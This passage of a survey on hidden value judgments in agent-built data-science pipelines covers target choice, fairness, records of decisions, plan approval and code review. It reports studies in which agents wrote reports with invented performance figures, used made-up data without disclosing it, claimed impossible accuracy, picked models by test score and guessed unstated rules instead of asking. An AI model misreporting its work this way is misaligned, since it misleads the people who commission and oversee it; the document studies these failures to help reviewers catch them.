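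Some evidence about newer models comes from outside data science. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 general computer tasks such as setting file permissions and transcribing audio. They made the goal, the background information or the rules about permitted actions unclear, or left them out. They ran each model with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and found that how often agents asked for clarification depended partly on the harness. With three of the harnesses, agents asked in only 9 to 11 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions, and with the fourth they asked in 27 per cent.

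When the rules were missing, agents finished 77.5 per cent of tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but followed the unstated rules in only 4.7 per cent of runs. A lender that doesn't tell its agent which columns are off limits can therefore expect a finished model and no warning. When the rules were present but unclear, agents followed them in 46.6 per cent of runs.

The two GPT-5.6 models did best with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five with incomplete ones. This suggests a model that is good at well-defined tasks won't necessarily handle incomplete instructions well. However, the comparison is weakened by the fact that nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask could not complete the task.

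The researchers created the gaps in the Ambig-DS tasks deliberately, but real users leave things out too. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines 203 cases in which one of three junior researchers rephrased a question after seeing an answer from an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. In 176 of these, the final question contained information missing from the first, most often the scope, such as the period or population. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from test questions, three agents, one based on GPT-5.4, tended to fill the gaps from what they had learned in training instead of asking.

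### Choosing a column and judging a proxy

The main limitation of Ambig-DS is that the column names "val_1" and "val_2" are meaningless. It tests whether an agent identifies the column the user had in mind, not whether that column is a fair proxy for what the user cares about. A hospital's table would have informative names, such as "total cost" and "chronic conditions". With those names, an agent would probably pick the intended column more often than in the test, but it might still fail to mention that cost understates the needs of people who struggle to get care.

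An instruction to predict total cost would count as complete under the rules of the test, so the correct behaviour would be to build the model without asking. An agent with a perfect score could therefore reproduce the care-programme tool that passed over sicker Black patients. To find that fault, an agent would have to question a clear instruction, which Stoisser and colleagues did not set out to measure. They also did not test unclear exclusion criteria or features that will be unavailable on the day of the decision, and they warn against reading their figures as failure rates for data science in general.

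### Sensitive attributes in generated pipelines

In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) examined which features ten language models select when asked to write code for seven prediction tasks, including credit, employment, insurance and reoffending. The attributes available for each task included sensitive ones such as race, sex and age, up to 11 ordinary ones, and three that were obviously irrelevant (an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number). Each task had 50 versions of the instruction.

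On average, a sensitive attribute appeared as a feature in about 88 per cent of the generated pipelines. The rate ranged from 71 per cent for Gemma 3 27B to 99 per cent for CodeGemma 7B. The models mostly left out the irrelevant attributes. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, used 89 per cent of the sensitive attributes but only 11 per cent of the irrelevant ones. The models therefore selected columns by meaning, which AutoGluon did not do.

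When Bui and colleagues asked for explicit rules instead of a trained model, sensitive attributes appeared much less often, in about 59 per cent of cases. Discrimination is more obvious in a line of code that refuses a loan because of someone's race than in a list of features that includes "race". When asked to look for sensitive attributes, the models recognised them about equally well in both kinds of code, so an inability to recognise them doesn't explain the difference.

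A general instruction to avoid biased code had little effect. Telling the models not to use sensitive attributes and to think step by step narrowed the gap between pipelines and explicit rules the most, but did not close it.

These results are weaker evidence of bias than Bui and colleagues suggest. Their reason is that the models did not follow fairness through unawareness, which means leaving out sensitive attributes, but leaving out race can harm the people it was meant to protect, as some of the cancer models showed. Their list of sensitive attributes also includes age in a task about insurance charges, where older people generally cost more. They acknowledge that a model with such a feature may or may not make biased predictions. They didn't run the code, so they could not compare results between groups.

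The instruction also told the models they could use any attribute on the list. A person given the same list might reasonably have taken that as permission.

The study does show that the models included these attributes without a stated reason. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, every pipeline treated the sensitive attribute as an ordinary feature, and none used it to measure or correct unfairness. The models received only names and descriptions, not data, so they could not have compared results with and without the attribute. A user who skimmed the code might not realise that including the attribute was a choice.

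The study tested code written in response to a single instruction, not agents that look at data and revise their work. Most of the models were fairly small. An agent that could see its results might drop a sensitive attribute that didn't improve the score, or keep one that improved it only slightly.

### Asking an agent to be fair

Richter and colleagues tested complete agents by having them build a model that detects melanoma from photographs. The training data contained more than 17,000 images labelled by skin tone. The researchers then tested the finished models on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin, which a panel of dermatologists had also classified.

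The study used two agents: AIDE, an early leader on a benchmark of Kaggle competitions, and MLZero, the agent that works with AutoGluon. The simplest instruction was written as if by a dermatologist asking for a model to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. Three longer versions each added something about fairness. Each agent ran seven times with each instruction, for 56 runs in all. The table shows what the resulting code did about skin tone.

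| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the lesions | Ignored skin tone | Used it as a feature in about half the runs |
| Also be fair towards skin tone | Ignored skin tone | Used it as a feature, and reweighted the data by diagnosis |
| Also minimize the AUC gap between light and dark skin | Measured the gap and tried to reduce it in 3 of 7 runs | Much the same as above, but reported AUC for each group in 2 of 7 runs |
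| Also consider filtering, reweighting or other methods | Measured the gap and tried to reduce it in all 7 runs | Reweighted the data by skin tone in 2 of 7 runs |

Simply asking AIDE to be fair did not change how it treated skin tone. MLZero's code included a fairness measure, but this weighted malignant and benign cases differently regardless of skin tone, so it did not address the request. Using skin tone as a feature was also questionable because the finished model was supposed to work from a folder of images alone, and doctors would have had to record each new patient's skin tone separately.

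More specific instructions changed the agents' code but did not reliably narrow the gap in AUC between skin tones. Even in pipelines that gave more weight to under-represented skin tones, the model often did little better than chance for the darkest group. The agents' models had AUCs at least 10 points below the dermatologists' results. They were also less accurate and less fair than three pipelines written by experts, and their results varied more from run to run.

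The experts built fairness into model selection. Their pipelines saved several versions of the model during training, then chose between them based on both the overall AUC and the gap between skin tones. The agents mostly tried to achieve fairness by reweighting the training data, but their search ranked candidates by predictive performance, which can discard a fairer model even if the instructions ask for fairness. The expert pipeline with the best fairness results had also removed duplicate and poor-quality images, so its advantage did not come from the selection rule alone.

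This small study covered one medical task and used old models, all released in spring 2025. AIDE ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, and MLZero ran on GPT-4.1. Newer models write much better code, so the accuracy gap between agents and experts may have narrowed or disappeared. The study is stronger evidence that a request for fairness can leave the code unchanged than it is of how well today's agents detect cancer.

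Before using AIDE, the researchers also had to fix a bug that stopped many of its scripts from running. In some runs no pipeline worked at all, but the agent still wrote final reports with invented performance figures.

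## Settling the choices before the work is handed over

In the Ambig-DS tests, agents guessed the target or the metric because the instruction left it out. Whoever commissions a model can prevent much of this guessing by writing down each choice beforehand and configuring the tool to match.

### A record of choices

A record of choices is a short document with one entry for each value judgment in the pipeline. Each entry has six parts: the question, the options considered, the option chosen and why, who gains or loses, who decided, and what would reopen the question. The last part matters because targets change over the course of a project. At CarCorp, keeping such a record would have meant adding an entry for each change of target, with the reason and the name of the person who decided.

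Suppose a hospital has 12,000 adult patients and 250 places in a programme of home visits by nurses. It wants to help the patients whose health will suffer most without extra care. About 2,000 patients live in outlying villages, and 500 of them have had no blood test in the past year, compared with 400 of the other 10,000. The hospital's record might look like this.

| Question | Options considered | Choice and reason | Who gains or loses | Who decided | What would reopen it |
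|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: what should the model predict? | Next year's spending; emergency admissions; flare-ups of chronic illness | Two or more recorded flare-ups within 12 months, because spending understates the need of people who struggle to get care | Sick patients with low bills gain; patients whose flare-ups no doctor records lose | Medical director, after meeting nurses and a patient panel | Nurses visit 100 patients chosen at random and find many unrecorded flare-ups in one group |
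| Rows: whose records count? | Delete patients with no recent blood test; fill in the average; keep them and mark the blank | Keep every adult registered for at least a year and mark blanks, because deletion would remove 25% of village patients and 4% of others | Village patients gain; newly registered patients lose, because the model cannot score them | Head nurse of the village clinics and the lead analyst | The hospital changes who gets a blood test |
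| Features: what may the model know? | Everything on file; everything except race; clinical facts and age | Diagnoses, medication, test results and age on 1 January. No past spending, postcode or race, because past spending reflects access to care | Patients who have had little treatment gain; patients whose illness shows up mainly in their bills lose | Medical director and patient panel | A trial shows that adding a barred column finds more ill patients in a group the model serves badly |
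| Metric: what makes one model better? | Accuracy; AUC; share of the top 250 who have the flare-ups | Share of the top 250, reported for village patients and others, because the hospital can help only 250 people | Patients far down the list lose, because the metric ignores their order | Medical director and lead analyst | The number of places changes by more than 50 |
| Cut-off: who gets an offer? | Risk above 50%; risk above 10%; the 250 highest scores | The 250 highest scores, but nobody below 10%, because the hospital counts a missed patient as nine times as bad as an unneeded place | The patient ranked 251st loses, however ill | Hospital board | Places stay empty, or many patients above 10% get no offer |

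Other people could defend different answers. A finance director might object to the target, and the patient ranked 251st might object to the cut-off, but both could find out why the hospital made each choice and whom to ask about it.

### Turning the record into instructions

Some entries can become settings in a tool. Enforcing an entry is safer than requesting it, because language models don't always follow instructions, as Bui and colleagues found with sensitive attributes. For example, removing a column from the table prevents it from becoming a feature, although other columns may still reveal much of what it contained.

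| Entry | Instruction to the tool | How the hospital enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Predict the column "two_flareups_12m" | Staff build the column first, from a written definition |
| Rows | Delete no records | Staff filter the table first, then compare row counts for each group after the run |
| Features | Use only the columns supplied | Staff remove spending, postcode and race from the tool's copy and keep race and postcode in a separate file for comparing groups |
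| Metric | Rank models by the share of the highest scorers who have the flare-ups | Staff score the final model on patients whose records the tool never had |
| Cut-off | Return a probability for every patient | Staff apply the cut-off themselves |
| Anything else | State the plan, then stop | The agent has no permission to train a model until somebody approves |

The metric has to be scaled to the size of the test set. If the hospital holds out a fifth of its 12,000 patients for testing, the 250 places become 50, so staff should check the top 50 of the 2,400 held-out patients.

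About half of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) restrict what an agent can do before it starts. But the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) felt they had little control, and some ran agents only in isolated environments. Their experience is another reason to remove a column from the data instead of asking the agent to ignore it.

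An AutoML tool needs only the settings, but an agent also needs an approval point, a place where it must stop until a person agrees to its plan. Since agents are poor at judging when to ask, the stop should be compulsory. The plan also has to be specific, unlike the one in Google's tutorial, which left the user little to approve. The hospital could require every plan to list:

- the column the agent will predict and the columns it will use
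- how many records each step will remove, for village patients and for others
- what it will do about missing values
- the metric, and the records on which it will calculate it
- every choice that the record of choices doesn't cover

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a working version of such a stop. The agent reviews a plan for ambiguities before carrying it out. If a consequential choice is unresolved, the agent must ask the user before doing any work that depends on the answer. Before reporting its results, it also reviews tool failures, recorded ambiguities and any significant changes it made along the way. The stop fails if the agent doesn't recognise a choice as consequential. A fixed list like the hospital's avoids this problem for the choices somebody thought of in advance.

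### Two systems that build in some control

*HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) presents an AutoML system whose users write constraints as logical rules before the search starts. They can require a processing step, forbid one or fix the order of several. They also declare the metric, the fairness measure and the sensitive groups, including combinations such as Black women. The software discards every pipeline that breaks a rule and searches the rest for the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. If two rules conflict, it applies neither and leaves people to decide which takes priority. After each round it looks for patterns in the results and proposes new rules, which users can accept, generalize or reject.

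Giovanelli and colleagues tested it on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. They compared an unrestricted search with searches that used rules written beforehand, rules learned during the search, or both, and gave each search 60 minutes. On German Credit, all four did about equally well. On Adult and COMPAS, using both kinds of rules found the best range of trade-offs, and rules written beforehand helped most in the first ten minutes.

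The rules that the software learned on German Credit depended heavily on the metric. To improve fairness, it proposed forbidding certain pipelines that had no step to reduce bias, but to improve accuracy, it proposed making the same processing steps mandatory. A user who had declared only accuracy would have seen only the second proposal.

These results are little evidence of how well people can use the system. The experiment automatically accepted any proposed rule that passed a numerical threshold, and Giovanelli and colleagues report no study with users. The test also relied on the standard benchmarks that Weerts and colleagues criticise. More importantly, the rules govern processing steps, and the dataset enters as a single line, after somebody has chosen the target and the records. HAMLET4Fairness could therefore enforce the hospital's metric but would not prompt anyone to question the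 hospital's target.

*VDSAgents* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives problem definition its own stage and divides the work among five language-model agents. The first describes the variables, works out what each row represents and judges which variables are relevant. Three others clean the data, build models and evaluate them. The fifth checks the others' work against three principles: results should hold on new data, the analysis should be practical to run, and conclusions should survive reasonable changes to the data or method. For example, it may fill in missing values by continent instead of by country to see whether the results change.

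Jiang and colleagues compared the system with two other agent systems, AutoKaggle and DataInterpreter, on nine datasets, running each until it had produced five valid results per dataset. The table gives the averages with GPT-4o as the language model. The performance score combines several measures, such as accuracy and precision, and a higher score is better.

| System | Attempts that produced a valid result | Performance score |
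|---|---|---|
| VDSAgents | 95% | 0.69 |
| DataInterpreter | 67% | 0.57 |
| AutoKaggle | 53% | 0.50 |

The checking agent seems to matter, since the score on an online shopping dataset fell from 0.71 to 0.47 without it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models would probably fail less often with any of the three systems.

None of this tests whether the system defines problems well. All nine datasets came with a known target, and the system was scored as if that target were correct. The separate definition stage doesn't even settle the target column, which the model-building agent identifies. People step in only if the code keeps failing, and Jiang and colleagues leave expert feedback at key decisions to future work. One language model therefore checks another's choices, which may catch errors but doesn't give the hospital a say in those choices.

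One of the system's automatic checks shows why the hospital needs a say in such choices. The check tests whether more than 85 per cent of the rows remain after cleaning. If an agent deleted every patient with no recent blood test, 11,100 of the hospital's 12,000 patients, or 92.5 per cent, would remain, so the data would pass even with a quarter of the village patients missing.

### Who should decide

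The data scientist can explain what each option would do and whether the data allow it, but that doesn't justify choosing alone. Managers know how many places are available and have the authority to answer for the result. Nurses know how a proxy goes wrong. For instance, a patient with few recorded flare-ups may live too far from a clinic to report them. Patients may know why people in the villages skip blood tests, and which questions they would resent or answer untruthfully.

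Affected people may also question the decision that the model serves. Weerts and colleagues mention that sending a defendant to a community service programme instead of jail can reduce the harm of wrongly labelling that person high-risk. A team that discusses only features and metrics will not think of this option.

The task force that recommended leaving race out of the kidney equation included patients alongside doctors and other specialists. Their membership doesn't show how much they influenced the result, and the dispute continued because other patients stood to lose a diagnosis. A panel should therefore include people who would lose under each of the main options. This is difficult because, as Weerts and colleagues note, teams often can't tell in advance which groups a system will fail.

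Consulting people doesn't settle who is responsible. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes how the police chief and the companies behind a facial recognition system blamed investigators after a false match led Detroit police to arrest a Black man. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use, and by the chief's own account it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A record of choices should name the senior person who accepted each choice, as well as the analyst who entered it.

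### How completely people fill in model documentation

The record resembles a model card, which is a short description of a model's uses, training and evaluation, and a datasheet, which is a similar description of a dataset. Both depend on people filling them in, and many model cards are largely empty.

Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, examined the model cards of 500 popular text-sentiment classifiers on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Four people read each card and marked 39 items as complete, partial or missing. Ninety-six per cent of the cards gave no information about bias, risks and limitations, and more than half lacked key details about training. The training data was disclosed for only about 15 per cent of the models.

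Model cards cover technical items more often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sampled 100 Hugging Face cards for many kinds of model and found that more than 90 per cent included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but more than 80 per cent did not address how to interpret the model. People seem to skip the items they would have to think about rather than copy from their code.

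These figures cover model cards on a public website, where many uploads are probably experiments. They don't cover datasheets or a hospital's internal files. Kadasi and colleagues also found that popular models tended to have better cards. Even a complete card would leave out much of what the hospital needs, because the Hugging Face template has no heading for which targets developers rejected or who made the choice.

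A language model could draft the missing parts, but it needs source material. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), cards had considerably more empty sections when the language model didn't have the research paper on the model being described. Without a record of the reason, an agent asked afterwards why the hospital chose flare-ups over spending could only guess.

People usually write a model card after the model works, when nothing depends on the card. The record is more likely to be completed because staff take the tool's settings from it, and they can't enter a metric if nobody has recorded one. The record can also supply much of the documentation that the law requires in some contexts.

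### Whether approval beforehand works better than checking afterwards

Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer. Others stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most research suggests people can't carry out the oversight described in these policies.

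People sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes overrule them badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently overrule recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Explanations don't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Green argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. He cites one partial exception, in which child-protection workers in Allegheny County overruled many of their tool's errors.

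People have similar trouble checking agents' finished work. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

Green's argument applies to people who judge individual outputs, such as a judge looking at one defendant's score. His definition of oversight excludes decisions about whether and how to use an algorithm. Approving "predict flare-ups, not spending" is a decision about how to use one. The medical director makes it once, in ordinary words and about a subject she knows, instead of looking for errors in thousands of scores. Green's remedy also comes before use. He proposes that an agency be required to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight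 works, and get public approval, but he doesn't report a trial of this.

Studies of people who approve agents' plans are not very encouraging, although approving a choice is plausibly easier than catching an error. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Three of the agent's plans were good and three were flawed, and only some participants could edit them. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well people's trust matched the plan's quality, group averages were 0.75 to 0.97 for the good plans but only 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed ones. Most participants trusted a flawed plan because it looked plausible.

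Editing helped with one flawed plan, which put two payments into a single step, so the agent made only one of them. No participant who had to accept this plan unchanged got the right result, compared with 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it. But on average, participants' edits made all three good plans worse. On one of these tasks, the success rate fell from about 92 to 79 per cent. In another task, the plan was correct but the agent then picked the wrong itinerary, an error that reviewing the plan could not have caught.

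Professional developers don't always read plans carefully either. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans coding agents write. Six skimmed them, limited their reading time or just accepted them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had got used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

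The format of a plan seems to affect how people review it. Felder and colleagues built a tool that divides a plan into parts, lists its assumptions and lets users challenge each one. A test with 16 developers compared it with the planning modes of two commercial agents. With the tool, more of the developers' comments were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control, but took longer. This is a reason to prefer short entries with named options to a long plan in prose.

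Seeing the agent's plan first may also influence the hospital's own choices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Green cites studies in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision first. The hospital should therefore complete its record before anyone reads the agent's plan, then compare the two.

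None of these studies compares reviewing a stated choice before the work begins with looking for its effects in the output. The plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* concerned everyday errands, and *Waypoint* compared two ways of reviewing plans for software. A direct test would present the same fault, such as using spending as a proxy for need, to two groups of nurses and managers. One group would see spending proposed as the target, along with two alternatives, and the other would see the finished model's scores and patient files. The researchers would then count how many people in each group objected.

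## Finding the choices in a finished pipeline

Many finished pipelines come without a record of the choices made in building them, so a reviewer has to reconstruct those choices. Most are in the code, including many that the written report leaves out.

### What to collect

The reviewer needs the code, the prompts (every instruction the agent received) and the logs (what the agent did, in order) as well as the report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. For each of four faults, such as training on the test data, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. A language model given only the paper judged 51 per cent of projects correctly, about as well as guessing. With the code and logs, it judged 74 per cent correctly, but it wrongly flagged 30 per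 cent of the sound projects. The researchers planted some of the faults, so faults that arise naturally may be harder to find.

Logs can also record the reasons for a choice. In one run, an agent tested its method on data it had invented instead of the data it was given. The agent didn't mention this in its paper, but the log recorded the reason, which was to speed up the work.

Finding the choices requires the final version of the code. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), about 23.5 per cent of agents on one task edited their final analysis script after they had started writing the report, so the report and the script can differ.

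There is little guidance on what shared code should include. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (Pollard, Sounack and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a checklist for medical prediction models, which would cover the code used to clean data, build features, and train and evaluate the models.

### A procedure for the review

1. Run the final script and check that it reproduces the figures in the report. This also catches invented results, which agents have sometimes reported.
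2. Read the script from top to bottom and mark every line that somebody could reasonably have written differently, with different results.
3. Check that the marked lines include the six kinds of choice in the table below.
4. Look for a statement in the report that matches each marked line. Note whether it agrees with the code, differs from it or is missing.
5. Look for steps in the report that the code doesn't carry out.
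6. List everything that differs or is missing, and send the list to whoever commissioned the model.

| Choice | What to look for in Python code | What is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The column the model learns to predict, and the line that created it | A threshold inside that line |
| Rows dropped | `dropna`, `drop_duplicates`, conditions in square brackets | `merge`, which by default drops records that appear in only one of two tables |
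| Columns selected | Lists of column names, `drop(columns=...)` | New columns calculated from sensitive ones |
| Gaps filled | `fillna`, `SimpleImputer` | Codes such as 999 that stand for a blank |
| Metric | `scoring=`, functions ending in `_score` | The library's default when the code names no metric |
| Cut-off | A comparison such as `> 0.5` | `predict`, which usually applies 0.5 without showing it |

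Records can also disappear in a line of code that doesn't look like a filter. *VIDEE* (2025) describes a test in which a coding agent joined 2,000 news articles into one long text and cut it off at a million characters, so its analysis covered only 500 to 700 of the articles. Comparing the number of records at the start and the end would have exposed the loss.

The reviewer should start from the code because a search that starts from the report can't find what the report omits. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 mismatches between published research papers and their code. The best of 22 language models found 46.7 per cent of them, and the models did worst on details that were in the code but missing from the paper. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model tends to take each claim in the paper and look for it in the code. When agents also searched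 from the code to the paper, the share of mismatches found rose from 59 to 80 per cent, with GPT-5.4 used in both cases.

That result depended on ignoring trivial lines. A simpler version that also worked in both directions found 75 per cent of the mismatches, but about a quarter of its reports were false alarms. A human reviewer who lists every line that loads a file or sets a chart's colours will also raise false alarms.

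### A worked example

Suppose an agent sends a lender this script, shown here without the lines that load libraries:

```
 1  loans = pd.read_csv("loans.csv")
 2  loans = loans[loans["start"] < "2024-01-01"]
 3  loans = loans.dropna(subset=["income"])
 4  loans["bad"] = loans["max_days_late_year1"] >= 90
 5  loans["savings"] = loans["savings"].fillna(0)
 6  cols = ["income", "savings", "age", "job_years", "credit_lines"]
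 7  X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(
 8      loans[cols], loans["bad"], test_size=0.2, random_state=1)
 9  model = GradientBoostingClassifier().fit(X_train, y_train)
10  risk = model.predict_proba(X_test)[:, 1]
11  print("AUC", roc_auc_score(y_test, risk))
12  print("Refused", (risk > 0.5).mean())
```

The agent's report reads: "We trained a gradient boosting model on loans made before 2024. It predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind in the first year, using income, savings, age, years in current job and number of credit lines. We counted blank savings as zero. The AUC was 0.81 on a random fifth of the loans. The model would refuse 4 per cent of applicants."

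| Line | Choice | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Use only loans made before 2024 | Yes |
| 3 | Delete loans with no recorded income | **No** |
| 4 | Predict arrears of 90 days or more in the first year | Yes |
| 5 | Count blank savings as zero | Yes |
| 6 | Use five columns, including age | Yes |
| 7–8 | Test on a random fifth of the loans | Yes |
| 9 | Use gradient boosting | Yes |
| 11 | Measure AUC | Yes |
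| 12 | Refuse anyone with a risk above 50 per cent | **No**, only the share refused |

The unreported choice in line 3 shrinks the share of the data that comes from any group whose incomes are missing more often than other people's. It also hides the fact that this type of model can't score a new applicant who states no income. The other unreported choice, the cut-off in line 12, is too high for a lender that considers an unpaid loan worse than a lost customer. With a lower cut-off, the lender would probably refuse more than 4 per cent of applicants.

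### Charting the choices in hundreds of scripts

Nobody can review hundreds of scripts this way by hand. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, present a system that does much of the work with language models:

1. It divides each script into lines that carry a decision and lines that don't, such as those that load files or draw charts. Every line must go into one category or the other.
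2. It divides the report into claims and links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it. A decision with no claim is an unreported choice. The system also flags claims that describe a decision differently from the code.
3. It compares decisions across scripts and merges those that do the same thing under different names. When in doubt, it keeps them apart, because a wrong merge would make analysts seem to agree when they don't.
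4. It groups rival options under the question they answer, which the researchers call a fork. The test is whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script. Deleting records with no income and filling in the average are rivals, but deleting those records and measuring AUC are not.

People settle the doubtful cases. The first two steps cost about $2 per analysis.

Balaji and colleagues applied the system to 223 analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, all using the same dataset. Agents had produced 204 of them for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, and human teams had produced the other 19 for an earlier study. The system found 3,946 decisions and grouped them into 777 options under 317 forks. The number of forks varied from about 281 to 317 across repeated runs on the same input, but the most common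 forks were stable.

From the reports alone, the system recovered about 64 per cent of the decisions in the agents' code and about 53 per cent of those in the humans' code. Only 7 to 9 per cent of decisions were never stated. This is much lower than the share the system failed to recover, because a decision counts as stated if someone with both the code and the report can link it to any claim.

The lender's script shows the difference. A reader could recover seven of its nine choices from the report, which doesn't state the other two. If the agent had added "after cleaning the data" to the report, a reviewer could link that phrase to line 3, and only one choice would be unstated. But someone with only the report still couldn't tell that the agent had deleted loans with no income, so only seven choices would be recoverable. Most of the decisions that the system couldn't recover were probably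 stated this vaguely.

The recovery rate is therefore the more useful figure for a manager who sees only the report. The share of unstated decisions is also less certain. It roughly doubled when a different language model did the linking, and the researchers don't know which result is closer to the truth.

They also estimated which choices were associated with different verdicts on the referees. The method for calculating standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, had the strongest association, nearly three times that of any other choice. The type of regression model and the handling of players with no skin-tone rating came next. Whether to drop those players is the same kind of choice as line 3 of the lender's script, and it is easy to mistake for routine cleaning. These estimates show only associations, because nobody assigned the choices at random, and they leave most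 of the variation in verdicts unexplained.

### Whether agents hide more than people

On this evidence, human reports omit at least as much as agents' reports. When a report mentioned a decision, the description matched the code 92 per cent of the time for agents and 85 per cent for people. Every agent analysis also came with a script and a log of the agent's reasoning, whereas only 19 of the 31 human teams in the original study had a script the researchers could use.

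Nineteen teams is a small sample, and those that shared their code may have been more careful than the rest. Balaji and colleagues do not treat the figures as a clean comparison, partly because their system recovered decisions less reliably from the human analyses. All the agents also ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. More importantly, the task was to test a hypothesis rather than build a predictive model, so nobody had to set a cut-off for decisions about people or ask whether a feature would be available in time. The percentages may therefore not hold for predictive models.

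People who build predictive models also leave a lot out of their reports. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) checked 53 studies against standard reporting checklists. Machine-learning studies met 28 per cent of the requirements and studies using conventional statistics met 38 per cent, although the machine-learning checklist came out after many of the studies. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies on sepsis, found that most reported AUC, but descriptions of missing data and the timing of features were inconsistent.

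The agents that Luo and colleagues studied did build predictors, but their papers had serious omissions. In five of 20 runs, one system used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes failed to disclose this. In three of those five runs, it reported 100 per cent accuracy on a task where the researchers had deliberately made 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels wrong. That score was impossible with so many wrong labels, but a reader who had only the paper might have been impressed by it.

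### Tools that follow records through the code

Line 3 of the lender's script shows that some records are dropped, but not whose records they are. *mlinspect* (Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that can show this. It runs the script, tracks each record, and compares the make-up of the data before and after each step. If a group's share changes by more than a set amount, the tool warns the user and highlights the line responsible.

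In one example, a table lists two people aged 60 and two aged 20. A filter that keeps one zip code removes one of the 20-year-olds, so the younger group's share falls from 50 to 33 per cent, even though the filter doesn't use age. The tool can track a group even after the script drops the column that identifies it. It also checks for features that may be illegal to use, such as gender.

Someone has to choose the threshold for a warning. The tool also examines only one step at a time. Grafberger (2024) acknowledges this limitation in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*. With a threshold of three percentage points, four steps that each removed two points would cut a group's share from 20 to 12 per cent without a warning. A reviewer should therefore also compare the group's share before the first step with its share after the last.

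The tool works only on code that uses standard operations from common libraries, so it would probably have missed the articles that the coding agent cut off. It also can't detect a bad target or cut-off, because neither removes any records. For a short script, printing the number of records in each group after every step gives much the same information.

### What code cannot show

Code rarely shows why somebody made a choice. The 0.5 in line 12 looks the same whether the lender's board debated it or the agent used it as a common default. Line 6 shows that the model uses age but not whether anyone considered that fair.

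A final script also omits the options that its author tried and rejected. Luo and colleagues gave one system five finished experiments, ranked by their results on the training and validation data. The system never chose the lowest-ranked experiment as the best when the test scores followed the same order, but it chose that experiment 49 per cent of the time when the researchers reversed the test scores. Choosing by test score makes a model look better than it is. A reader can find out how many alternatives were tried from the logs, if they are complete, but not from the winning script.

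Even the logs don't record options that nobody considered. A script that predicts patients' spending contains nothing about predicting their illness instead. The code and logs also may not show that `loans.csv` contains only people whose applications the lender approved.

To find such gaps, the reviewer needs something to compare the script with. A list of standard choices helps but will be incomplete. Balaji and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the most common decision points in their 223 analyses were missing from the list Bertran and colleagues had used for the same agents. Other analysts' scripts for a similar task are a good supplement because they may include options this analyst never considered.

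The reviewer can then ask whoever commissioned the model why they chose each option and what else they considered. If they say the agent picked an option, someone with the authority to decide still has to make that choice.

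## Testing whether a different choice would change the outcome

A list of every choice in a pipeline doesn't show which ones matter. The lender's script counted blank savings as zero, which may or may not have changed who got a loan. One way to find out is multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis under every combination of defensible choices and reports the spread of results.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93). The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, prior beliefs and ratings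 of each other's work did not readily explain the spread. For researchers who can't recruit that many teams, the study recommends multiverse analysis or a closely related method, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

### How to run a multiverse analysis

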